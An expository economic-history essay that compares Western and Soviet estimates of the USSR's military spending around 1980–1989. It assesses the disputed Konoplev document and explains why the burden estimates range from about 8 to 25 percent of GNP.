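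Lee's series climbed steeply. One version, in constant 1970 rubles, starts at 46.5 billion in 1970, slightly below the middle of the CIA's range for that year. By 1980 it reaches 117 billion, or 18 percent of GNP, while the middle of the CIA's range is 70.5 billion. Much of Lee's increase comes after 1975, when the CIA's later counts showed arms purchases levelling off. Unless those counts were badly wrong, Lee's growth rate was too high. Other estimates by Lee for 1980 are lower, at 93 to 106 billion rubles in current prices.

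An archival document from 1937 gives some support to the idea behind the method. In it, Soviet officials worried that if they published too much about heavy industry, outsiders could work out the volume of arms procurement by subtraction. But officials who understood this danger also had reason to leave out or blur the numbers the calculation required, which makes it less likely to work with the yearbooks of the 1970s.

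### Steinberg's hidden flows and Wiles's conjecture

Dmitri Steinberg, an independent economist, suspected that the official national accounts left out most defense production. If so, it could not be found by subtracting from published output. He built a complete, balanced set of alternative accounts, adding the flows between producers and users of goods and money that the official tables omitted. His estimate for 1980 was 81.2 billion rubles, or 13.1 percent of GNP.

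The accounts were elaborate, but they rested on that initial suspicion, which nobody has confirmed. Making the accounts balance shows that the story is consistent, but not that the hidden flows existed.

Peter Wiles, a British economist, proposed that Soviet statisticians subtracted the value of worn-out or obsolete weapons from the value of new ones and counted only the difference. If the military bought 30 billion rubles' worth of new weapons in a year and wrote off 25 billion of old ones, only 5 billion would appear in the national accounts. The statisticians could then have hidden five-sixths of procurement without inventing any figures. This too was a hunch, and no later evidence has supported it.

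The estimates for 1980 fall into distinct groups. All the percentages below use GNP at established prices.

| Estimate for 1980 | Basis | Billion rubles | Share of GNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIA | official budget plus hidden items | 96–107 | 15.5–17.3% |
| Lee | remainder of machinery output | 93–106 | 15.0–17.1% |
| CIA | direct costing | 94 | 15.2% |
| Steinberg | reconstructed national accounts | 81.2 | 13.1% |
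| Masliukov and Glubokov | state budget, revised definition | 48.9 | 7.9% |
| SIPRI | official budget plus additions | 48.7 | 7.9% |
| Published budget | | 17.1 | 2.8% |

Four quite different methods gave results between 13 and 17 percent. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the analysts had worked independently and without knowing what answer to expect. Lee collected totals that had reached the West through defectors and intelligence channels, which he called benchmark data. They were the 50 billion rubles for 1970 that had embarrassed the CIA, about 58 billion for 1972, about 100 billion for 1980 and more than 150 billion for 1982. An analyst who had heard that the 1980 total was about 100 billion would have been more inclined to believe a calculation that came close to it.

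The leaked totals show spending rising by half between 1980 and 1982, which is very unlikely because the CIA thought it was growing by about 2 percent a year. The totals for those two years probably use different prices or different definitions of defense.

### The figure announced in May 1989

On May 30, 1989, Gorbachev told the country's new legislature that defense would cost 77.3 billion rubles that year, nearly four times the published budget. He gave the deputies no breakdown. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a former chief of the general staff, told journalists that the total was "a full figure, an honest figure" and that "for the first time, we know ourselves what we are spending", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Puts Military Budget at $119 Billion*.

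Soviet officials calculated that 77.3 billion rubles was 8.4 percent of GNP, compared with 5.9 percent for the United States. Shortly before the announcement, a joint CIA and DIA report had put the Soviet defense budget higher, at 110 to 125 billion rubles, or 15 to 17 percent of GNP, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Must Do More to Reach Arms Cut Goal, U.S. Says*.

Masliukov and Glubokov later supplied the shares from which Harrison derived this breakdown. The rows fall slightly short of 77.3 billion because of rounding.

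| Category, 1989 | Billion rubles | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and equipment | 35.2 | 46% |
| Maintenance of the armed forces | 21.0 | 27% |
| Research and development | 14.3 | 18% |
| Construction | 4.0 | 5% |
| Pensions | 2.6 | 3% |

These proportions are fairly close to the CIA's estimates for 1965 to 1984. The two sides gave similar breakdowns of Soviet military spending but disagreed about the total.

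Papers from the Soviet side describe the old published budget, 20.2 billion rubles, as the part of the new total that covered maintenance, construction and pensions, but those three items come to 27.6 billion in the breakdown above. Either the old budget covered only some of these costs, or officials had redrawn the categories.

Outside experts doubted the figure from the first day. Becker, the RAND analyst who had studied the burden in 1981, said it "seems quite short", and Jan Vanous of the consultancy PlanEcon called it "kind of low". Masliukov and Glubokov defended the total but listed items it left out, including the administration of the defense industry, some research institutes and colleges, investment in arms factories, and stockpiles for wartime mobilization. Together these items came to as much as 15 billion rubles, and adding them would raise the burden to 10 percent of GNP. The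 two men argued, however, that most countries would not count such items as defense spending either.

The CIA's analysts concluded that the true figure for 1989 could be 130 to 160 billion rubles. According to Harrison's Hoover Institution article, they called Gorbachev's number "a best effort for the present" and suspected that the Soviet government still did not know how heavily it was subsidizing arms production. Steinberg went to Moscow in 1990 and 1991 to look for hidden costs and questioned officials at the state statistical agency and former managers of arms factories. He could not raise the total for 1989 above 133 billion.

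Masliukov and Glubokov give GNP in 1989 as 924 billion rubles. On that basis, the CIA's range is 14 to 17 percent of GNP and Steinberg's ceiling is a little over 14 percent, though Harrison puts that ceiling at just over 15. Steinberg's inquiry is the better check on the CIA because he looked for money inside the Soviet system and did not rely on American counts of tanks. But his access was limited, and he found that the defense ministry still had a complete monopoly on information about its finances.

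In the abstract of *Secrets, Lies, and Half Truths*, Harrison judges the announced figure "probably better than a half-truth". The figure was certainly political as well as accounting-based, since a senior official had proposed during the preparations that the government simply construct an acceptable total. Masliukov and Glubokov recalculated spending back to 1960 using the 1989 definition, so anything the 1989 total left out is probably missing from their whole series. Their figures for earlier years therefore deserve the same caution, and their 8 percent for 1980 does not independently confirm the 8 percent for 1989.

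### What Gorbachev's 20 percent referred to

In a 1990 speech in the Urals city of Nizhny Tagil, Gorbachev said that military spending had reached 18 percent of national income (net material product) during the 1980s. Segrillo converts this to 13.4 percent of GNP, well above the 8.4 percent that Gorbachev had announced the year before and close to Steinberg's estimates.

Later writers quote the figure from Gorbachev's memoirs. In the English edition, he recalls discovering on taking office in 1985 that military spending was 20 percent of gross national product (GNP), not 6 percent. Harrison finds no basis for this in anything the government released, and doubts that anyone would have given a Soviet leader GNP figures as early as 1985.

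In the Russian text, *Жизнь и реформы* ("Life and Reforms"), Gorbachev instead writes that military spending turned out to be 40 percent of the state budget, not 16. His 20 percent figure is the output of the military-industrial complex as a share of gross social product. This Soviet measure added up the output of every enterprise, so it counted steel once as steel and again as part of a tank.

The total output of the arms ministries does not measure the defense burden, because they also made many civilian goods. Leonid Brezhnev, then the Soviet leader, told a party congress in 1971 that 42 percent of their output was for civilian use. By 1980 their factories were making all of the country's television sets, radios and cameras, and nearly half of its refrigerators.

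Gorbachev's claim that defense took 40 percent of the state budget is more relevant. Total budget outlays in 1980 were 294.6 billion rubles, so 40 percent would have been about 118 billion, or 19 percent of GNP. However, he gives no source, and the rest of the passage is hard to reconcile with the record. He says his government overcame the defense industry's resistance and published these data, but the data it published in 1989 put defense at about 16 percent of the state budget, the figure he rejects. His recollection may reflect something he heard in office, but it is not enough by itself to support an estimate.

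### The Konoplev report

The highest estimate of the Soviet burden comes from a photocopy that Wiles received in 1991 or 1992 from a sender he did not know. He showed it privately to a few colleagues, including Harrison, and they thought it was probably genuine. Wiles decided to keep it out of circulation until somebody confirmed it or ten years had passed. No one had confirmed it when he died in 1997, and Harrison published the contents after the ten years had passed.

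The document is 13 typewritten pages, dated January 7, 1981, and stamped secret. According to its title, it is a report on the use of defense allocations in the 1976–1980 five-year plan. It bears the signature of Boris Konoplev, the Communist Party chief of Perm, a region with many arms factories. Its stated purpose was to help prepare Brezhnev's report to a party congress the following month.

According to the document, the Soviet Union spent 165.6 billion rubles on defense in 1980. That is over 50 percent more than the DIA's highest estimate and more than three times the figure from Masliukov and Glubokov.

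| Billion rubles | 1976 | 1977 | 1978 | 1979 | 1980 | 1981 (apparently planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense spending | 133.71 | 140.07 | 146.43 | 152.79 | 165.56 | 176.11 |
| Rise since the year before | | 6.36 | 6.36 | 6.36 | 12.77 | 10.55 |

The increases for 1977, 1978 and 1979 are identical to the nearest ten million rubles. Maintenance of the armed forces takes exactly 40 percent of the five-year total, weapons exactly 25 percent, and research and construction exactly 10 percent each. The ground forces receive exactly 25 percent of the maintenance money, and the air defense troops receive exactly 15 percent of the ground forces' share. Actual spending does not divide into such exact proportions, so these figures cannot be records of it.

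Wiles thought the round percentages might show how Soviet planners worked. The Politburo could have set a total, and the defense ministry could have divided it by customary percentages at each level, with exceptions for items such as pensions, which depended on the number of veterans. Harrison prefers another explanation, that Konoplev's staff may have obtained the total from the finance ministry, been refused details by the military, and worked out the ruble amounts from rough percentages. A restricted history of wartime finance that the defense ministry produced for its own readers in 1967 similarly gave a few totals, with percentages and index numbers to fill the gaps. A forger who started with an invented total would also have produced round percentages.

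#### Where the extra money is

Harrison compared the document's annual average with the 1989 figures to see which items made it so large.

| Category | Konoplev, average for 1976–80 (billion rubles) | Official figure for 1989 (billion rubles) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance of the armed forces | 59.1 | 21.0 | 38.1 |
| Weapons and equipment | 37.0 | 35.2 | 1.7 |
| Research and development | 14.8 | 14.3 | 0.5 |
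| Construction | 14.8 | 4.0 | 10.8 |
| Pensions | 0.8 | 2.6 | −1.8 |
| Forces abroad, advisers and foreign bases | 21.4 | not listed | 21.4 |
| Total | 147.7 | 77.3 | 70.4 |

Most scholars believed that the official accounts understated weapons above all, because the state subsidized arms production. If Konoplev's figures were the full, unsubsidized cost, the largest difference should be in weapons. Instead it is in maintenance, and the strategic missile forces alone account for 103 billion rubles of maintenance over the five years. The weapons figures look closer than they are, because the comparison uses Konoplev's figures for the late 1970s and Masliukov and Glubokov's for 1989. Their total for 1980 is well below their total for 1989, so for the same years their spending on weapons was presumably below Konoplev's too.

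Julian Cooper, a specialist on the Soviet defense industry, suggested to Harrison that the document might use artificial prices modelled on American ones. Such prices would inflate the total, and especially the cost of keeping soldiers, as Holzman had found in the CIA's dollar estimates. Harrison agrees that this could explain the size and pattern of the gap. But the document never mentions special prices, and he thinks the government would have kept such a calculation even more secret than the true budget.

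Other entries are odd whatever prices were used. The entry for Soviet forces in Afghanistan is 16.5 billion rubles over the five years, 50 percent more than for those in East Germany. The Soviet Union invaded in December 1979, so nearly all of this money would have to have been spent in 1980, when total defense spending rose by only 12.8 billion. Rent for foreign ports and air bases comes to about 10 billion rubles in 1980, well over half of the published defense budget.

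#### Whether the document is genuine

Harrison found no obvious motive for a forgery, and the document did not seem to be part of a wider campaign of deception. Still, its existence is hard to explain. Konoplev's committee had the same name as the powerful Military-Industrial Commission that Masliukov later headed, but it was a different organization, and no other source mentions it. In the Supreme Soviet, Konoplev chaired a committee on housing. His friendship with the defense minister, Dmitri Ustinov, might explain why he was chosen, but Ustinov could have supplied the figures himself.

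Military sources later said that only four men knew the true total for defense spending. Masliukov recalled that officials could not send such figures to a typing pool and had to pass them from hand to hand. Given this secrecy, it is unclear why anyone would have asked a regional party chief to compile them for a stage-managed public congress.

Without a record of who had held the document, Harrison scored it out of ten on each of four tests.

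| Test | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 7 | a photocopy, but with a stamp, a signature and a copy number |
| Completeness of context | 6 | the larger document it belonged to is missing |
| Resemblance to similar documents | 8 | it looks like an archived official report |
| Corroboration | 0 | no other source supports the figures |

The document's total score on the four tests is 21 out of 40, which Harrison compares to tossing a coin. Even odds may be too generous, because a competent forger would take care over stamps, file numbers and official language, so a fake could do well on everything except corroboration. Harrison says nearly all of the many hundreds of Soviet documents he has handled would score close to full marks on all four tests.

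#### From 165.6 billion rubles to a share of GNP

To compare the document with other countries' accounts, Harrison removed items that the international rules for national accounts do not count as military consumption. He took out 16.6 billion rubles for construction, because civilians can also use airfields and docks. He also removed 0.9 billion for pensions, which pay for past service, and the 10 billion in rent for foreign bases. This leaves 138.1 billion rubles, or 22 to 25 percent of GNP.

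The higher percentage, at factor cost, is right only if Konoplev's figures are free of subsidies. If they are based on American prices, as Cooper suspected, neither percentage means much, because the spending and the GNP would be valued at different prices. Taken at face value, the percentages put the Soviet defense burden in 1980 level with those of Germany and Japan in 1939, when military spending took 23 and 22 percent of national income. Harrison knew of no other major power that had carried such a burden without planning a war of aggression or facing an immediate attack.

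Steinberg's last estimate, 20 to 21 percent of GNP for 1987 and 1988, partly supports the document. But he included foreign aid, preparations for mobilization and other costs that Harrison's narrower definition leaves out. The leaked total for 1980, about 100 billion rubles, contradicts the document, although the leaked total for 1982, more than 150 billion, is similar to the document's figure.

In 2003 Harrison recommended suspending judgment until someone authenticated the document. No confirmation seems to have appeared since, and his later work does not rely on the document. In his Hoover Institution article, he gives the DIA's 107 billion rubles as the highest estimate for 1980 and concludes that the burden had been close to 15 percent for years. When he tabulated the estimates for 1980 again in 2017, he included figures from the CIA, SIPRI and the published budget, but not Konoplev's.

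## Why the estimates run from 8 to 25 percent of national output

The estimates of Soviet defense spending for 1980, including the one from the Konoplev document, fall into four widely separated groups. The figure given below for the document is Harrison's adjusted total of 138.1 billion rubles.

| Estimates for 1980 | Billion rubles | Share of state budget | Share of GNP, established prices |
|---|---|---|---|
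| Published budget | 17.1 | 5.8% | 2.8% |
| SIPRI; Masliukov and Glubokov | 48.7–48.9 | 16.5–16.6% | 7.9% |
| Steinberg; CIA; Lee; DIA | 81.2–107 | 27.6–36.3% | 13.1–17.3% |
| Konoplev document, adjusted | 138.1 | 46.9% | 22.3% |

Rosefielde's estimate of 16.5 percent for 1977 also belongs in the third group. The Konoplev figure becomes 24.6 percent if GNP is measured at factor cost, which is the source of the "25 percent" for 1980. The published budget was false, but the defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, was still repeating its 3 percent figure in March 1989.

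The remaining estimates differ mainly because analysts disagree about what weapons really cost, which activities count as defense and how large the economy was. The question of what the country could have made instead underlies all three. Analysts could disagree about all of this even if they agreed on the number of tanks and soldiers.

### Subsidized weapons and the heavy ruble

Because the state subsidized arms, a ruble of military spending bought more than a ruble of civilian spending. Economists call the military ruble a "heavy ruble." Harrison uses Steinberg's figures for 1988 to calculate how much more it bought.

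| Weapons and equipment bought in 1988 | Billion rubles |
|---|---|
| Paid by the military | 34.2 |
| State subsidies to the defense industry | 20.4 |
| Costs shifted to the industry's civilian products | 3.8 |
| Subsidies from the industry's suppliers | 20.5 |
| Full cost | 78.9 |

One heavy ruble was worth about 2.3 ordinary ones (78.9 divided by 34.2). Christopher Davis, another specialist Harrison quotes, thought a defense ruble bought three to four times as much machinery as a civilian one.

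This correction can be applied to the 48.9 billion rubles that Masliukov and Glubokov gave for 1980. Weapons made up 46 percent of their total for 1989. If the share was the same in 1980, the military paid 22.3 billion rubles for weapons and 26.6 billion for everything else. When weapons are valued at full cost, the matching measure of national output is GNP at factor cost, which was 561 billion rubles.

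| Ordinary rubles per heavy ruble | Weapons | Everything else | Total | Share of GNP, factor cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no subsidy) | 22.3 | 26.6 | 48.9 | 8.7% |
| 2.3 | 51.3 | 26.6 | 77.9 | 13.9% |
| 3 | 66.9 | 26.6 | 93.5 | 16.7% |
| 4 | 89.2 | 26.6 | 115.8 | 20.6% |

At a ratio of 3, the total is within a billion rubles of the CIA's 94 billion. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation applies proportions from the late 1980s to 1980. But any ratio between 2.3 and 3 puts the official figure among the estimates of the CIA, Lee and Steinberg. Prices alone could therefore explain most of the gap between 8 and 15 percent, even if Soviet officials hid no weapons.

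Subsidies do not explain the Konoplev document's original figure of 165.6 billion rubles. Even at a ratio of 4, the total is 50 billion rubles short.

For years the CIA's analysts doubted that these subsidies existed. In *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* (1975), they found no evidence that the state still subsidized arms after the price reform of 1967. They thought arms plants might at most be earning lower profits, perhaps 4 percent when machinery makers averaged 14. Correcting for that would have raised the cost of defense by about 9 percent. They also thought their spending estimate was unlikely to be more than 20 percent too low, which would have added about one percentage point to the burden. Thirteen months later the agency roughly doubled its estimate, which is a reason to be cautious about its later figures too.

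### What counts as defense

Some spending serves both military and civilian purposes, and some prepares for a war that may never come. Harrison prefers the narrow definition in the international rules for national accounts. He objects to broad definitions because every economy has roads, docks and factories that add to both its military potential and its productive capacity. Some writers stretched the definition until most of the Soviet economy appeared to serve the military.

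Smaller differences in what the estimates count explain less of the range. In Noren's account of the 1976 revision, the CIA's narrow and broad definitions differed by about two points of GNP. The items that Masliukov and Glubokov left out of the 1989 total were worth a little over one and a half points.

The Committee on the Present Danger, a private American group that campaigned for a stronger defense against the Soviet Union, gave a much higher estimate of 23 to 25 percent of GNP. It released this estimate on May 16, 1989, two weeks before Gorbachev announced his figure of 77.3 billion rubles. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy* (1989), the committee said other estimates omitted most military research, pensions, parts of the space program and the "war management system", presumably the bunkers and communications for running the country in wartime.

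Those items are too small to make up the difference. The CIA and the DIA had just put the burden at 15 to 17 percent, eight points lower. Eight percent of the official 1989 GNP of 924 billion rubles is 74 billion. In the official accounts for that year, research and pensions together came to 16.9 billion. The CIA did count research, which was about a fifth of its estimate. But even if it had missed both, space and war management would still have to account for 57 billion rubles, far more than the 35 billion the military officially paid for all its weapons.

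The committee also thought that defense took about half of the Soviet budget. Masliukov and Glubokov's figures imply a state budget of about 480 billion rubles in 1989, and half of that is 26 percent of GNP, so the committee's two claims are reasonably consistent. Both imply far more than Steinberg's ceiling of 133 billion rubles for that year. The committee's percentages of GNP imply 213 to 231 billion.

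#### Steinberg's two figures

Steinberg's own results seem to conflict. Applying his 20 to 21 percent share for 1987 and 1988 to official 1989 GNP gives defense spending of 185 to 194 billion rubles, at least 52 billion above his ceiling.

Prices may explain part of this gap. If Steinberg's percentage refers to GNP at factor cost, applying the CIA's ratio for 1982 gives a 1989 base of only about 837 billion rubles. Then 20 to 21 percent is 167 to 176 billion, and the gap shrinks to between 34 and 43 billion.

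The estimates also cover different years. Julian Cooper's figures, listed in a collection of estimates on the blog Nintil, are 16 percent for 1988 and 14 percent for 1989. That two-point fall equals about 17 billion rubles, which leaves a gap of 18 to 26 billion.

The rest of the gap would come from differences in coverage, since Steinberg's percentage included foreign aid and preparations for mobilization. If the items that Masliukov and Glubokov excluded account for 15 billion, foreign aid and anything else would need to account for only 3 to 11 billion. This is a rough reconciliation, not Steinberg's own accounting. If his 133 billion already included some of the wartime reserves, foreign aid would have to be larger. He also reconstructed GNP himself, which could widen or narrow the gap. Both figures can still be right, and the lower one is closer to what most countries call defense spending.

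### How large the economy was

The estimated defense burden is higher if the economy was smaller than Soviet statisticians reported. Steinberg's figure of 133 billion rubles for defense spending is 14 percent of an economy of 924 billion. If the economy was actually a fifth smaller, or 739 billion, the same spending is 18 percent of it.

Even estimates based on official figures can differ because they use different values for GNP. Masliukov and Glubokov put the 1980 burden at 7.4 percent rather than 7.9 because they used a GNP of 661.9 billion rubles instead of 619 billion. Harrison suspects a typing error, since an extra 6 and a misplaced decimal point would turn 619 into 661.9. Their figure also implies that GNP grew by only 17 percent from 1980 to 1985, compared with 25 to 28 percent in comparable series.

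The joint CIA and DIA report of 1989 is also easy to misread. According to the Los Angeles Times, it put defense spending at 110 to 125 billion rubles, or 15 to 17 percent of GNP. Those figures imply a GNP of about 735 billion rubles, a fifth below the official 1989 total of 924 billion, probably because the agencies used an earlier year or earlier prices. Dividing their ruble figures by the official total gives only 12 to 13.5 percent.

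#### Output that nobody wanted

There were good reasons to think the Soviet economy was smaller than its national accounts showed. In *The Myth of Output Collapse after Communism*, Aslund (2000) argued that communist managers overstated production, probably by about 5 percent of GDP, because their bonuses depended on output. Much of what they did produce was hard to sell. Soviet canneries, for example, turned excellent fish into preserves that were often inedible, and the national accounts recorded the canning as value added. Aslund thought such unsalable output came to around 20 percent of GDP in most communist countries by the end of communist rule.

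Aslund also compared the Soviet economy with the American one. In 1990 the CIA put Soviet GDP per head at 43 percent of the American level. The European Comparison Program, an international study that worked with Soviet statisticians, put it at 32 percent. The CIA's estimate of Soviet GDP was therefore about a third higher than the program's. Dividing the CIA's estimate of defense spending by the lower GDP figure raises the burden from 16 or 17 percent to about 22 percent. Aslund put the burden at about a quarter of GDP, because he thought even the lower GDP figure made too little allowance for poor quality and shortages.

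This calculation changes what the percentage measures. The dispute between 43 and 32 percent was about the dollar value of Soviet output. A lower dollar value does not by itself mean that Soviet GNP was smaller in rubles or that more rubles went to the military.

In 1975 the CIA had addressed a related puzzle, which it called the GNP paradox. The Soviet economy was about half the size of the American one and its military was at least as large, yet both countries seemed to spend about the same share of output on defense. This was possible because soldiers and weapons were cheap in the Soviet Union compared with food and consumer goods. The CIA put Soviet defense in 1973 at 7 percent of GNP when measured in rubles (23 billion of 353 billion), but 10 percent when measured in dollars (90 billion of 914 billion). The agency soon discovered that its ruble figures were too low, but it was right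 to measure the burden in rubles.

Aslund's 22 percent can still serve as an estimate of the military's share of useful output. That share was larger than its share of recorded output if civilian goods were much worse than their prices suggested and weapons were not. But a cannery that ruined good fish still used up workers, metal and fuel, so a measure of how much of its effort the country devoted to defense should include the ruined fish in total output.

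#### The smallest estimates

Other critics argued that the Soviet economy was far smaller than estimated. Igor Birman, an émigré economist, complained that Western specialists had been very slow to notice Soviet economic problems. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan said the economy was only a third as large as had been thought. Deseret News' *How strong is Russia really* reported that a group of Soviet economists visiting Washington in 1990 put it at 14 to 28 percent of the American economy, compared with the CIA's figure of about 60 percent.

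Those numbers are hard to reconcile with the CIA's count of Soviet forces. If military spending was 15 percent of output in an economy 60 percent the size of the American one, the same spending would be 32 percent of output in an economy 28 percent the size. At 14 percent the size, the burden would be 64 percent, higher than in 1942, when the Soviet Union was fighting for its survival. Either the economy was larger than this or the forces were much cheaper than anyone thought.

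*Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* concludes that the CIA's estimates of Soviet GNP were probably too high, but that the evidence that they were three or four times too high is weak. A country as poor as Upper Volta, the West African state now named Burkina Faso, could not have built the Soviet military, though some people called the Soviet Union an "Upper Volta with nuclear weapons". The economic historian Angus Maddison, an authority on national accounts, considered the CIA's estimates of Soviet growth the best available.

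It is quite plausible that the Soviet economy was somewhat smaller than the official figures showed and that defense took 18 percent of output, but not that it took 30 percent or more.

### What the country could have made instead

All these percentages measure what defense cost to produce. Economists would rather know its opportunity cost, the value of what the same people and materials would have produced in their best alternative use. Rush Greenslade, the CIA's leading expert on the Soviet economy, argued around 1970 that no single percentage could measure opportunity cost for the Soviet Union.

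Greenslade, in *The Many Burdens of Defense in the Soviet Union*, starts with a gun that costs $10. The resources used to make it could instead have produced 11 pounds of butter or four pipe wrenches. In a competitive market that has had time to adjust, the 11 pounds of butter would sell for about $10, and so would the four wrenches. If the four wrenches sold for more, firms would move workers and steel into making wrenches until the difference disappeared. The cost of the gun then equals the value of what the country gave up to make it.

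Without that movement, the four wrenches might be worth $8 and the butter either $6 or $12. Applying these ratios to a defense burden of 15 percent gives very different results.

| What the resources would have made | Value per $10 of defense | A 15 percent burden becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrenches | $8 | 12% |
| Butter, if worth little | $6 | 9% |
| Butter, if worth more | $12 | 18% |

Greenslade thought the Soviet economy was permanently in this condition. In the United States, a cosmetics company could hire as good a chemist as a chemical company could by offering similar pay. Soviet resources moved only when officials ordered it, and often the orders didn't work. Factories made their own tools and spare parts at high cost because they could not rely on specialized suppliers. Some consumer goods piled up while others were always short. Khrushchev tried to expand the chemical industry at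 the expense of steel, with mediocre results.

The country's gain from cutting defense therefore depended on what it cut and where the resources went. When Khrushchev reduced the army in the mid-1950s, many of the men went to the Virgin Lands, a huge area that the government was plowing up for grain. Greenslade judged that the gain in output was much larger than the saving in defense costs, though the country could not repeat the transfer.

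Advanced weapons were at the other extreme. Military laboratories had the priority and demanding customers usual in the military sector, and they were also relatively free from Communist Party interference. Their scientists would have lost all three advantages in a civilian ministry. The CIA argued similarly in 1975 that a tank plant could switch to making tractors efficiently if it kept its priority, but that the state could not give priority to everything. Greenslade also thought that returns on civilian investment had fallen so low that moving military money there would add little to growth. He concluded that the opportunity cost of research and investment was probably below the ruble cost.

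Many people, including some of Greenslade's colleagues, argued the opposite, that ruble prices understated the loss to civilian industry because the military took the best engineers and materials. Greenslade found this plausible for the early 1960s, when spending on advanced weapons jumped and growth fell abruptly. But planners can deal with particular shortages given enough time, and productivity growth kept declining for the rest of the decade, so he blamed the way the whole economy was run.

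Hildebrandt and Staugaard's model of military priority gives reason to doubt that Greenslade's lower figure covers the whole loss. Their result is compatible with his because he asked what the country would gain by moving resources out of defense, while they examined the damage from always serving defense first during a shortage. The state could have repaired some of that damage by changing the rules for sharing scarce supplies, without cutting the military budget.

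Greenslade nevertheless recommended the ruble share of GNP as less misleading than any other single measure. The alternatives varied widely. When the CIA put defense at 8 percent of GNP, it also estimated that defense took about three-quarters of research and development, a fifth of machinery, 9 percent of labor and 5 percent of fixed capital. None of these shares shows what the resources would have been worth elsewhere. Dollar prices were more misleading, implying that shifting half of defense spending to households would raise consumption by more than 11 percent. The gain in rubles was under 6 percent, and Greenslade suspected that even this was too high.

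### The figures that survive

Four figures remain usable, provided nobody treats them as rival answers to one question.

| Share of national output | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About 8% | What the military paid, at subsidized prices and on a narrow definition |
| 13–17% | The full ruble cost of the armed forces, as a share of recorded output |
| About 18% | A cost near the middle of that range, if real output was a fifth smaller than recorded |
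| 20–21% | A wider set of costs in 1987–88, including foreign aid and preparations for mobilization |

The estimates of 22 to 25 percent have much weaker support. Nothing corroborates the Konoplev document, and the Committee on the Present Danger's extra items do not add up to its total. Aslund's estimate of a quarter depends on the size of the deduction for poor quality, which is very hard to measure.

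The best range for the share of Soviet resources that went to the military is 13 to 17 percent of GNP, and 15 percent is a fair single number. Without the arms, households would not necessarily have been richer by 15 percent of GNP, because missile design bureaus had no obvious civilian customers, though soldiers could have moved to farm work.

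## What growth statistics and other countries show about the cost of the burden

A military burden of 15 percent of GNP might lower a country's living standard by a fixed share, or it might slow the economy a little more each year until the country could no longer sustain the spending. Soviet growth figures are the obvious place to look for evidence of which effect occurred. The growth rates below are Western estimates, and the defense shares come from the CIA's final series.

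| Period | Average annual growth of GNP | Defense share of GNP |
|---|---|---|
| 1951–55 | 5.5% | falling from 24% in 1951 |
| 1956–60 | 5.9% | down to 14% by 1959 |
| 1961–65 | 5.0% | 14–16% |
| 1966–70 | 5.2% | 14–16% |
| 1971–75 | 3.7% | 14–16% |
| 1976–80 | 2.7% | 14–16% |

For the whole decade from 1975 to 1985, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gorbachev’s Economy* puts growth at 2 percent a year.

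Soviet growth roughly halved between the 1960s and the late 1970s while the defense burden barely changed, so the burden alone cannot explain the slowdown. The economy also grew quickly in the early 1950s, when the burden was heaviest.

The burden stayed level because military spending slowed along with the economy. Noren suggests that falling growth led Soviet leaders to restrain military spending. If so, the level burden was partly a result of the slowdown, and comparing the two columns cannot show how much the burden contributed to that slowdown.

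The 1950s also fit the idea of a damaging burden better than they seem to. Between 1951 and 1959, the non-defense share of GNP rose from 76 to 86 percent. With GNP growing by about 5.7 percent a year, civilian output must have grown by more than 7 percent a year. Once the defense share stopped falling, civilian output could grow only as fast as GNP. Households and civilian industry lost more than one and a half points of annual growth around 1960 simply because the state had finished demobilizing.

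### A lower level or slower growth

Harrison explains why a heavy burden need not slow an economy permanently. Suppose the military's share of output rises and then stays at its new level. If the state takes the extra money from household consumption, investment and growth do not change. Households' living standards fall by the amount taken and then rise at the old rate.

If the state takes the money from investment, the country builds fewer machines and factories, and growth slows for a time. But when capital is scarcer, each additional machine adds more to output, so growth gradually returns to its old rate. Output still remains lower than it would otherwise have been.

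The size of the loss depends on capital's contribution to production. With a capital share of one third, 1 percent more capital raises output by about a third of 1 percent. Simon's *On the Soviet-American Macroeconomic Competition* uses a capital share of one third for both the Soviet Union and the United States. In the standard growth model, which Robert Solow published in 1956, long-run output per worker is proportional to the investment share raised to the power *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the capital share. When *a* is one third, output per worker is proportional to the square root of the investment share.

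Cutting investment from 30 to 25 percent of output therefore multiplies long-run output by the square root of 25/30, or 0.913, a loss of about 9 percent. The one-sixth fall in investment's share directly lowers output by about a third as much, or less than 6 percent. The total loss is larger because lower output also leaves less to invest, which lowers output again.

Here is the same calculation for an economy that produces 100 units and raises its defense burden from 10 to 15 percent. The last two columns give long-run results relative to what the economy would otherwise have produced.

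| | Before | Taken from consumption | Taken from investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 100 | 91.3 |
| Defense | 10 | 15 | 13.7 |
| Investment | 30 | 30 | 22.8 |
| Consumption | 60 | 55 | 54.8 |

Households end up consuming almost the same amount either way. Taking the money from investment spares households at first, but they lose later as the economy falls behind. The military also gets less in the long run, because it gets 15 percent of a smaller total.

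Growth slows only slightly, even at the beginning. If the economy had been growing by 3 percent a year and 5 percent of its capital wore out annually, growth would drop to about 2.6 percent in the first year after the cut and then recover. Half of the eventual loss would occur within about 13 years.

Abolishing the military gives an upper limit for this effect. If the Soviet Union had moved the whole 15 percent of output it spent on the military into investment, raising investment from 30 to 45 percent of output, long-run output in the model would have been about 22 percent higher. Annual growth would have been roughly half a percentage point higher over the first thirty years. Actual growth fell by about three points between the late 1950s and the late 1970s, which is more than taking money from investment can explain under the standard assumptions.

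The military also probably did not hold total investment down for long. According to Simon's review of the research, the Soviet rate of investment more than doubled between 1950 and 1987. The military's share of GNP fell by ten points during the 1950s, which could have paid for a good part of the increase, and households presumably paid for much of the rest. There were exceptions. In January 1968, Helms told Congress that recent Soviet decisions had favored defense and, to a lesser extent, consumption, while neglecting investment in industry and agriculture. He expected growth to suffer eventually.

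The standard model leaves out some ways a military could do lasting harm. It treats improvements in productivity as coming from outside the economy, so it cannot capture the loss when, for example, the military takes the best research staff. It also omits the losses in civilian factories whose materials went to arms plants. Either loss could reduce growth without reducing investment.

#### What comparisons across countries find

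Economists who compared many countries after the Second World War have had trouble finding evidence for the historian Paul Kennedy's 1988 argument that excessive military spending typically leads great powers into economic decline. According to Harrison's summary, some found that countries with higher military spending grew slightly faster, and others that they grew slightly slower. In some studies the direction depended on how rich the country was, and in others there was no reliable relationship.

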